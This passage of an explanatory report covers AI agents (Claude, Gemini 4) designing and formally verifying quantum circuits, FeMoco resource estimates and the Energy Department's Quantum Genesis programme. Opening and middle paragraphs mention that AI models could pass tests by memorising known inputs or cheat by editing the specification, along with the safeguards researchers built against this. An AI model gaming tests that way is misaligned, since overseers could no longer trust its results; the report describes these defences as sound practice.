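The AI model could also learn to pass the test without solving the problem, for instance by storing the answers to known test inputs. To prevent this, Khattar's team generates the inputs from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so any change to the circuit produces new test inputs. In competitions, the team also mixes in a secret number to stop people from making trivial changes until they get an easy test.

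Gu's team has a formal proof for part of the elliptic-curve result. Claude wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to 林, it shows that 590 rounds of divsteps are always enough and that the method for recovering past choices works. It does not cover the complete circuit or its gate and qubit counts. The circuit runs only 533 rounds, because inputs that need more are rare enough to fit within the permitted failures. The evidence that the circuit works on almost all inputs therefore comes from sampling.

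### Google DeepMind's proved programs

A month later, Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI produced quantum programs with complete proofs. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) used teams of agents running on Gemini 4, Google's latest AI model. The researchers began each task with a Lean specification of what the program must do. The agents had to supply the program, a count of the resources it uses, and proofs that both are correct.

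In its basic form, each proof shows that if the qubits start in a state that meets certain conditions, they will end in a state that meets certain others. For the three-bit AND above, the proof shows that if the scratch and output qubits start at 0, the output qubit will end up holding the answer and the scratch qubit will return to 0. The proof covers every input, including superpositions.

Agents that can edit files could cheat by changing the specification into something easier to prove. A separate verifier therefore compares every submission with a fixed copy of the original specification, and an idea counts as a result only after the verifier accepts it. The agent teams share verified solutions, useful partial proofs and failed ideas through a wiki, and they discuss one another's proposals in scheduled online conferences.

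The table shows four of the results. Cost here means the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, so the figures are not directly comparable with Gu's, which count Toffoli gates. A standard construction builds one Toffoli gate from four T gates.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating an arcsine | More than 108 million | 370,000 | More than 290 times |
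| How fusion fuel slows a fast particle | 5.42 quadrillion | 459 trillion | 11.8 times |
| Motion of electrons and nuclei in a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 quadrillion | 606 trillion | 8.22 times |
| Energy levels of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 trillion | 437 billion | 2.49 times |

The agents also improved on Grover's algorithm, a quantum method for searching a list, when the machine can check several items at once. These gains were smaller, at most 1.22 times for finding one target and 2.57 times for finding all of them.

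In the fusion task, 218 electrons and one fast-moving helium nucleus travel among 216 fixed protons. The standard method splits the system's energy into many simple terms, and the number of steps is proportional to the sum of their sizes. This sum has to allow for every state the qubits can represent, including impossible ones in which many electrons crowd into one place.

At most two electrons can occupy the same point, and they must have opposite spins. The agents' program represents the electrons on a grid of positions, where it can use this rule to stop impossible states from inflating the total. This reduces the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates. The program also uses 4,338 logical qubits instead of 5,650, which brings the overall saving to a factor of 11.8.

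The researchers calculated the resources previously needed for the fusion task themselves, using a formula and parameters from an earlier paper. For some tasks, they also updated the published baseline with other researchers' later improvements. This makes the comparison fairer because the agents get no credit for ideas already in the literature.

### Sampled tests or formal proof

DeepMind's agents achieved most of their largest gain using only sampled tests. In the arcsine task, they first searched only among circuits that a conventional computer could test in seconds. This reduced the circuit's resource score to 415,000, about 1/260 of the earlier design's. They then used Lean to explore circuits outside that group and reduced the score by another 11%. Quick tests let a search try many designs, so it makes sense to use them first wherever they work.

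Sampling does not work for the fusion task as a whole, because the task's circuit creates superpositions that a conventional computer cannot simulate at full size. The same is true of most complete simulations in physics and chemistry, the problems ASQC wants to solve. A team that relies on sampling can improve the arithmetic inside such a simulation but cannot safely redesign the whole program. Formal proof is therefore more valuable for ASQC's larger aims, even if sampling finds improvements faster.

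A proof still depends on its specification. If the researchers enter the wrong charge for a nucleus, the agents can prove that a program correctly simulates the wrong molecule. The proofs also assume perfect gates, so they don't show how the program would behave on noisy hardware. DeepMind has released its Lean library, specifications and verified solutions, according to らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), a Japanese-language news item quoting the company's announcement. Other researchers can now check the specifications, where a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed.

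Khattar and colleagues have started a public contest with $150,000 in prizes for better circuits in fusion simulation, chemistry and the type of decoding that DQI uses. Their software can run 102,400 tests of a decoding circuit in two and a half minutes on a single processor core. The contest results should help show whether Claude's DQI circuit is close to the best possible or can still be improved substantially.

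### Encryption

More efficient arithmetic also reduces the estimated computing resources needed to break some of today's encryption with a future quantum computer. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to lower an estimate for a widely used encryption system. Research groups have handled the risk differently. Khattar and colleagues recount that in March 2026 researchers withheld the circuits behind one such estimate and instead released a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a circuit passes the tests without revealing it. Participants in a public competition then used the same testing software to cut the number of Toffolis roughly in half. Gu's team published its circuits, while Khattar's contest covers only problems unrelated to breaking encryption.

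### From circuits to codes

Language models have already designed circuits for error correction. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) presents a program, written by a language model, that builds circuits for preparing a logical 0 in surface codes. The program uses one general rule for every code distance except 3, which it handles as a special case. The researchers tested it at distances 3, 5, 7 and 9. They required the model to state how each new program differed from earlier ones, which makes the search less likely to repeat ideas. These circuits are closer to ASQC's work than arithmetic circuits are, but the surface code itself was already known.

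Finding a new error-correcting code is harder to automate than designing an arithmetic circuit. A single run can reveal an error in an arithmetic circuit, but a good code fails too rarely for direct simulation to measure its failure rate. A faster decoder such as Cascade would let the evaluator test more designs. Lean could prove that a code's checks are compatible or that the code has a certain distance, but it could not prove that the assumed noise matches the actual noise in the atoms.

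The circuit papers support one of the ideas behind application-aware error correction. Claude's DQI circuit saves qubits by allowing failures on rare inputs, and DeepMind's fusion program only has to be correct for states that electrons can occupy. In both cases, the search saved resources by giving up accuracy that the application did not need. The goal of ASQC is to do the same with hardware errors.

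Better circuits also make error correction slightly easier. A circuit with a tenth as many gates can tolerate a logical error rate ten times as high. In the earlier example with a suppression factor of 2, relaxing the target error rate from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion reduces the code distance from 59 to 53 and the number of physical qubits per logical qubit by 19%. The main benefit is speed, because the circuit would run up to ten times faster.

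For codesign, ASQC would probably need a different score from the one Gu's team used. Their score, the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the number of logical qubits, is the same whichever code is used, so it can't identify cases where a slightly longer circuit is better because it suits a much smaller code. A score based on the number of atoms and the total running time would let the search compare combinations of circuit and code, although each evaluation would take much longer.

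## The scientific problems and the machines they need

ASQC's problems will come from quantum simulation, materials science, chemistry and nuclear science. According to Preskill (2024), a good problem for a quantum computer is easy for it to solve, hard for an ordinary computer and physically relevant. Few problems meet all three conditions. Approximate methods on ordinary computers already work well for most molecules and materials. They fail mainly on "strongly correlated" ones, in which electrons influence each other too much for a program to treat each one separately.

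### One problem from each field

A typical problem in quantum simulation is predicting how a magnet changes over time. In the Heisenberg model, each atom has a spin, which acts like a tiny bar magnet, and neighbouring spins interact. A scientist prepares a known pattern of spins, lets it evolve and measures the magnetisation. A 10 × 10 grid of spins needs only 100 logical qubits, but its state has about 10³⁰ amplitudes. Programs on ordinary computers can compress such a state while it has little entanglement, but entanglement usually grows quickly as the spins interact.

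A million T gates would allow roughly 37 Trotter steps. The grid has 180 pairs of neighbours, and each step applies three rotations to every pair, or 540 in total. Building one rotation accurate to about one part in 100,000 takes around 50 T gates, so each step takes about 27,000.

For materials science, the standard problem is the Fermi–Hubbard model, a simplified picture of a solid in which electrons hop between neighbouring sites on a grid and repel each other when two share a site. Physicists want to know whether these two effects are enough to explain high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at temperatures well above those of ordinary superconductors. A quantum computer would estimate the system's energy and how strongly its electrons pair up. Each site needs two qubits, one for each electron spin, so a 10 × 10 grid needs 200.

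One of the main classical methods, quantum Monte Carlo, averages over random samples. In many problems involving electrons, the positive and negative samples nearly cancel, and the answer is lost in statistical noise. Another method, the density matrix renormalisation group (DMRG), compresses the quantum state well for a line of atoms but much less well for a wide grid.

These models are simpler than the materials that engineers want. ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, includes two projects with more practical goals in its *QC3 project descriptions* (2026). The company Infleqtion will use a neutral-atom computer to search for new superconductors. Alice & Bob USA has $3.9 million to develop algorithms for designing permanent magnets without rare-earth metals, which would be useful in motors and generators.

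A well-studied test case in chemistry is FeMoco, a cluster of metal and sulphur atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. A quantum computer would calculate the cluster's lowest energy.

A comparable problem in nuclear science is calculating the energy levels of a nucleus from the forces between its protons and neutrons. These forces are strong and can act among three particles at a time, so the number of configurations a classical program must consider grows very quickly. One approach places the particles on a three-dimensional grid. Each point needs four qubits, one for each combination of particle type and spin, so a 6 × 6 × 6 grid needs 864 qubits.

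| Field | Problem | Logical qubits | Gates | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum simulation | Heisenberg model, 10 × 10 | 100 | Up to about 1 million | Just over 10,000 |
| Materials science | Fermi–Hubbard model, 10 × 10 | 200 | Up to about 1 million | Just over 10,000 |
| Chemistry | Lowest energy of FeMoco | 1,137 | 340 million | 3.2 million |
| Nuclear science | Energy levels of a nucleus, 6 × 6 × 6 | 864 | Up to about 1 billion | More than 20,000 |

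Only the chemistry row comes from a detailed estimate. The gate and physical-qubit figures in the other rows are the limits of the machines QuEra expects to run those problems on, Libra and its successor. QuEra's *What applications will early fault-tolerant quantum computers run first?* assigns magnets and the Fermi–Hubbard model to Libra, and chemistry and nuclear problems to the successor. It gives no gate counts for nuclear problems, so that row is the least certain. Google DeepMind's fusion program, which simulates plasma rather than the inside of a nucleus, needs about 106 billion T gates, over 100 times more than Libra's successor could reliably run.

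QuEra also reports that codesign has cut the physical qubits needed for typical million-gate simulations by a factor of about 100, and the running time by a factor of about 1,000, compared with estimates from a few years ago. The company has an interest in optimistic figures, but estimates for simulating FeMoco have fallen on a similar scale.

### Why FeMoco became the test case

FeMoco is the active part of nitrogenase, an enzyme that makes ammonia at room temperature and ordinary pressure, whereas fertiliser factories need high temperatures and pressures. Chemists want to understand how the enzyme works, partly to design better catalysts.

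The usual target is "chemical accuracy", which *Split-Evolution Quantum Phase Estimation for Particle-Conserving Hamiltonians* (2026) sets at 0.0016 hartree (the hartree is the standard unit of energy in quantum chemistry). At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about five. Explaining the reaction at FeMoco would also require energies for several of its stages, so a single calculation would be a small part of the work.

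Researchers simplify the cluster by considering only the orbitals, or electron states, most involved in its chemistry. The two common models have 54 and 76 orbitals. Each orbital can hold two electrons of opposite spin, so the smaller model needs 108 qubits to represent the electrons. A 108-qubit state has about 3 × 10³² amplitudes.

### How the number of gates fell

Markus Reiher and colleagues made FeMoco a benchmark in 2017 by estimating the resources needed to simulate its 54-orbital model. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) gives the early requirement as 111 logical qubits and about 10¹⁵ T gates. At 10 microseconds per gate, the calculation would take more than 300 years. Another common starting figure is 50 trillion Toffoli gates, equivalent to 200 trillion T gates. This lower figure probably reflects a less demanding accuracy target.

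The current estimate is about 340 million Toffolis, roughly 150,000 times fewer than 50 trillion. Three changes to the algorithm account for much of the reduction.

The 2017 method simulated the electrons with Trotter steps, which need many small rotations. Qubitization, which Dominic Berry and colleagues applied to FeMoco in 2019, replaces the time steps with an operation whose phase depends directly on the energy. The number of times the computer must repeat it is about

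πλ / (2ε)

Here ε is the allowed error in the energy and λ is the sum of the sizes of the terms that make up the energy. If λ were 300 hartree and ε were 0.001 hartree, the computer would need about 470,000 repetitions. Making λ smaller or each repetition simpler reduces the total amount of computation.

Tensor hypercontraction makes each repetition simpler. The circuit has to load a table of the forces between electrons in 54 orbitals, which has 54⁴ entries, or about 8.5 million. In 2021 Joonho Lee and colleagues approximated this table by multiplying together much smaller ones. With 350 auxiliary functions, for example, the smaller tables have about 141,000 entries, 60 times fewer. The approximation reduced the estimate to about 5.3 billion Toffolis.

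Spectrum amplification, which Guang Hao Low and colleagues introduced for chemistry in 2025, reduces the number of repetitions. The method shifts the energy scale so that the lowest energy is close to zero, then measures a quantity proportional to the square root of the energy. Near zero, a square root changes faster than the number itself. If the energy rises from 1.00% to 1.01% of the full range, its square root rises from 10.00% to about 10.05%, a change five times as large. The computer needs fewer repetitions to detect this larger change.

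The new algorithm needs 1,137 logical qubits, about ten times the old one's 111, because it uses working space to load and process the tables. The extra qubits are usually worthwhile because the older design, though it would fit on a smaller machine, would take too long to run.

### The error rate and physical qubits FeMoco needs

A run with 340 million Toffolis needs magic states with an error rate of about one in 3 billion to limit the chance that any state is faulty to 10%. The cultivated states in Hirano and colleagues' simulations had three errors per million, which would introduce about 1,000 faults into the run. The machine would need distillation or a better form of cultivation.

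The logical qubits also have to preserve their information throughout the calculation. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) estimates that the calculation for the 54-orbital model would take 2.73 hours. At one microsecond per round of error checks, that is 9.8 billion rounds for each of 1,137 logical qubits, or about 11 trillion chances for a memory error. To keep the chance of failure to 10%, the error rate must be no more than about one in 100 trillion per logical qubit per round.

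The surface-code rule gives the code distance. Suppose the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold and the constant A is 0.1, a typical value. The expected number of memory errors during the run is then about 0.11 at distance 25 and 0.011 at distance 27. The estimate uses distance 27, which takes

2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457

physical qubits per logical qubit, or 1.66 million for all 1,137. The complete estimate is 3.22 million. The other 1.56 million qubits would provide magic states and space to connect distant logical qubits, so storing the data accounts for only about half of the machine.

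The 76-orbital model needs 4.37 million physical qubits and 8.71 hours. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits* also presents simpler arithmetic circuits that cut the time to 7.81 hours and the chance that the full calculation fails from 7.9% to 7.1%. The researchers could test the new rotation circuits on every possible input because the numbers have at most 16 bits.

Neutral atoms would be slower. At the Harvard machine's 4.45 milliseconds per round, 9.8 billion rounds would take about 500 days. If transversal gates and fast decoding reduced each Toffoli to a single round, the run would take about 18 days. The machine would also need a higher suppression factor. At the measured value of 2.14, reaching one error in 100 trillion with the surface code would require a code distance of 77 and 13.5 million atoms for the data alone.

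QuEra's planned successor to Libra, with more than 1,000 logical qubits and one error per billion operations, looks close to what the 54-orbital model needs, but whether it could solve FeMoco also depends on how well it stores idle qubits. At that error rate, the 340 million Toffolis would have a 71% chance of running without a fault. Most of the logical qubits, however, spend most of the run waiting. At one round per Toffoli, they would wait through nearly 390 billion qubit-rounds, so a memory error rate of one in a billion would cause about 390 errors. At the rate that Zhao and colleagues simulated, 1.3 in 10 trillion, the expected number would be 0.05.

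Different hardware can change the estimate greatly. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives 6,808 qubits and 23.6 hours for the 54-orbital model, about 470 times fewer qubits than the surface-code estimate but nearly nine times the runtime. Cat qubits are superconducting devices that naturally suppress bit flips, so the error-correcting code deals mainly with phase flips. Like most such estimates, this one assumes a qubit quality that has yet to be reached in large numbers.

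### What the estimates leave out

Phase estimation works only if the computer starts in a state that resembles the one the chemist wants. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026) gives the chance of finding the lowest energy, in the ideal case, as

γ = |⟨Ψ_trial|Ψ₀⟩|²

Ψ₀ is the true lowest-energy state, Ψ_trial is the starting state, and γ measures how much they overlap. If γ is 10%, on average one run in ten gives the lowest energy, and the others usually give higher energies. A chemist would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. For the 54-orbital FeMoco model, that would increase the total time from 2.73 hours to about 60 hours.

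A better starting state raises γ but takes more gates to prepare. The cat-qubit estimate leaves out this preparation and describes the omission as standard practice in the field. Published gate counts are therefore closer to the number of gates needed for one attempt than to the total needed to get an answer. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* examines how the choice of orbitals affects the overlap and the difficulty of preparing the state for seven molecular systems, including FeMoco.

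Application-aware error correction could reduce the resources needed for each attempt, but it cannot fix a poor starting state. To reduce the total resources needed for a molecule, an ASQC team would have to include state preparation in its codesign.

### The Energy Department's plan for 2028

Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, set a 2028 target before the mission began. In *Powering the Future of Quantum*, Gil (2025) wrote that current machines can run circuits thousands of gates deep and called for a machine that could run millions of gates.

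The plan became a programme called Quantum Genesis in June 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026) describes three parts:

- The Q Competition aims to demonstrate fault-tolerant systems in 2028 with logical qubits "numbering in the low hundreds".
- A national user facility will give American scientists access to several kinds of quantum computer.
- A research programme will look for scientific applications and use them to guide the design of the machines.

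The programme follows an executive order on quantum computing. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the order requires the machine to have scientific uses that could lead to economically significant ones. The order also directed the energy secretary to publish technical specifications by late September.

The department opened the competition on 17 September. American companies that reach certain milestones can share up to $215 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*), about 18 times ASQC's award. An earlier request for information asked about 150 to 250 logical qubits (Washington Technology, 2026, *Energy unveils plan to create scientifically-relevant quantum computer*), but the competition requires 100 or more, according to Ivezic (2026, *DOE $215M Q Competition*).

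QuEra plans 256 logical qubits for Libra in 2028, so the machine would meet any of these targets if it arrives on time. It would still be too small for FeMoco, because the current algorithm needs more than 1,000 logical qubits and hundreds of millions of gates, while the targets go up to 250 logical qubits and a million gates. The 2017 design needs only 111 logical qubits, but a billion times too many gates. The spin and Fermi–Hubbard problems are a much better match for a machine of this size.

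### The eight priority applications

The Department of Energy announced eight Quantum Genesis Priority Applications on 8 October, the same day as ASQC's award. *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (Department of Energy, 2026) says they will guide work on the new machines and focus it on scientifically valuable problems. A separate announcement sets out each of the eight. In June the department had mentioned chemistry, materials science, plasma physics and high-energy physics as target fields, two of which are also ASQC fields.

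The main criticism is that the department listed problems for judging the first machines without publishing the benchmarks. Ivezic (2026) makes this argument in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications* and also argues that resource estimates show gaps in the plan.

Problems with the same name can differ greatly in difficulty. "Simulate a superconductor" could mean modeling a 4 × 4 grid that a laptop can handle or a 20 × 20 grid that no computer can solve reliably. A useful benchmark would specify the system, the quantity to calculate, the permitted error and the time limit, and include the best classical result. Without these details, a company could choose an easy version and truthfully report that its machine had run a priority application.

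The Department of Energy does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly. It could reply that the competition pays for milestones, so agreements with individual companies may contain precise tests. If the department published fixed tests too early, companies might also build machines that do well on those tests and little else. Private milestones would protect the department's money, but outside scientists still couldn't compare the machines.

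DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up its *Quantum Benchmarking* programme to create quantitative measures of progress towards particular uses. DARPA said it was unclear what size and quality of quantum computer, "if any", would bring the expected advances. The Energy Department's *DOE QIS Roadmap* also treats the extent of quantum advantage, and the resources needed for it, as open research questions.

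### How far today's machines are from a useful problem

Quantinuum and the bank JPMorgan Chase have run small algorithms built only from fault-tolerant parts, and *Physical Review X* published the work in November 2026. Quantinuum's Helios processor has 98 physical qubits, fewer than the number of logical qubits in the smallest FeMoco design.

Error rates give a rough measure of the remaining gap. Berthusen and colleagues measured a 0.028% error rate for logical Clifford operations on Helios, which would allow a circuit of around 3,600 operations (one divided by the error rate).

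| Machine or problem | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Helios, at its measured logical error rate | 3,600 |
| Spin or Fermi–Hubbard problem, 10 × 10 | 1 million |
| FeMoco, 54 orbitals | 340 million |

The smallest useful problems therefore need circuits nearly 300 times longer, and FeMoco needs circuits almost 100,000 times longer. The real gap is larger, because the measured operations were Clifford gates and useful problems also need magic states. Neutral-atom machines face a larger gap because their error rates are higher.

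The hardware could close much of this gap. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum Algorithms* (2025) reports that experimentalists expect current technology to reach 100 logical qubits and a million gates. According to the paper, a lack of incentive to invest is more worrying than any engineering obstacle. If the first machines don't solve problems that people care about, governments and companies may not pay for larger ones.

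### Whether classical computers will get there first

Quantum computers are competing with classical methods that keep improving. A classical program doesn't need to store all 3 × 10³² amplitudes of FeMoco's state if it can find a good approximation. In January 2026, Garnet Chan's group at the California Institute of Technology reported a classical estimate of the lowest energy of the 76-orbital model, with an expected error within chemical accuracy. If the estimate is right, the most famous chemistry problem for quantum computers can be solved without one, at least in that form.

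Phase estimation may depend on classical methods, because it needs a starting state that overlaps strongly with the target state, and chemists normally get that starting state from a classical calculation. But a calculation good enough to provide it may already be close to the right energy. Quantum computers best suit molecules for which classical methods can find roughly the right state but not an accurate energy, and nobody knows how many such molecules there are.

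AI also improves classical computing methods. Neural networks can represent a complicated quantum state with far fewer numbers than a full list of amplitudes, and they can learn from earlier calculations to predict the properties of new materials. Faster progress in AI could improve both methods before large quantum computers exist.

One reply is that a classical estimate usually comes without a guarantee of accuracy. Chan's group had to judge the error from how its approximations behaved, whereas phase estimation has a known accuracy if the machine works and the starting state is good enough. An independent quantum calculation would therefore be valuable even if it only confirmed the classical answer. Classical methods that work for FeMoco's lowest energy may fail for other stages of the reaction.

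The case for quantum computers is stronger for problems that involve change over time. Classical methods can often find a lowest-energy state because such states tend to have limited entanglement. But when a magnet or a set of electrons evolves from a simple starting pattern, entanglement can keep growing until no known method can compress the state. A quantum computer avoids this difficulty because each additional time step takes about the same number of gates. For these problems, the scientist can also choose a starting state that is easy to prepare.

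Quantum computers may outperform classical ones on these simulations first, but the simulations have less obvious practical value than a better fertiliser catalyst. In *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (2025), Google Quantum AI researchers divide the path to useful applications into five stages. They argue that two central stages get too little support: finding specific problems on which a quantum computer should have an advantage, and connecting those problems to practical uses.

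AI may also help improve quantum computing. Claude and Gemini have found circuits that need fewer gates. Preskill suggests that quantum computers could in turn produce training data for AI. A model trained on unreliable calculations of strongly correlated materials will reproduce their errors, but a few hundred accurate results from a quantum computer could correct the model. It could then make predictions for thousands of similar materials on ordinary hardware, and the quantum computer would be needed only where its predictions are least certain.
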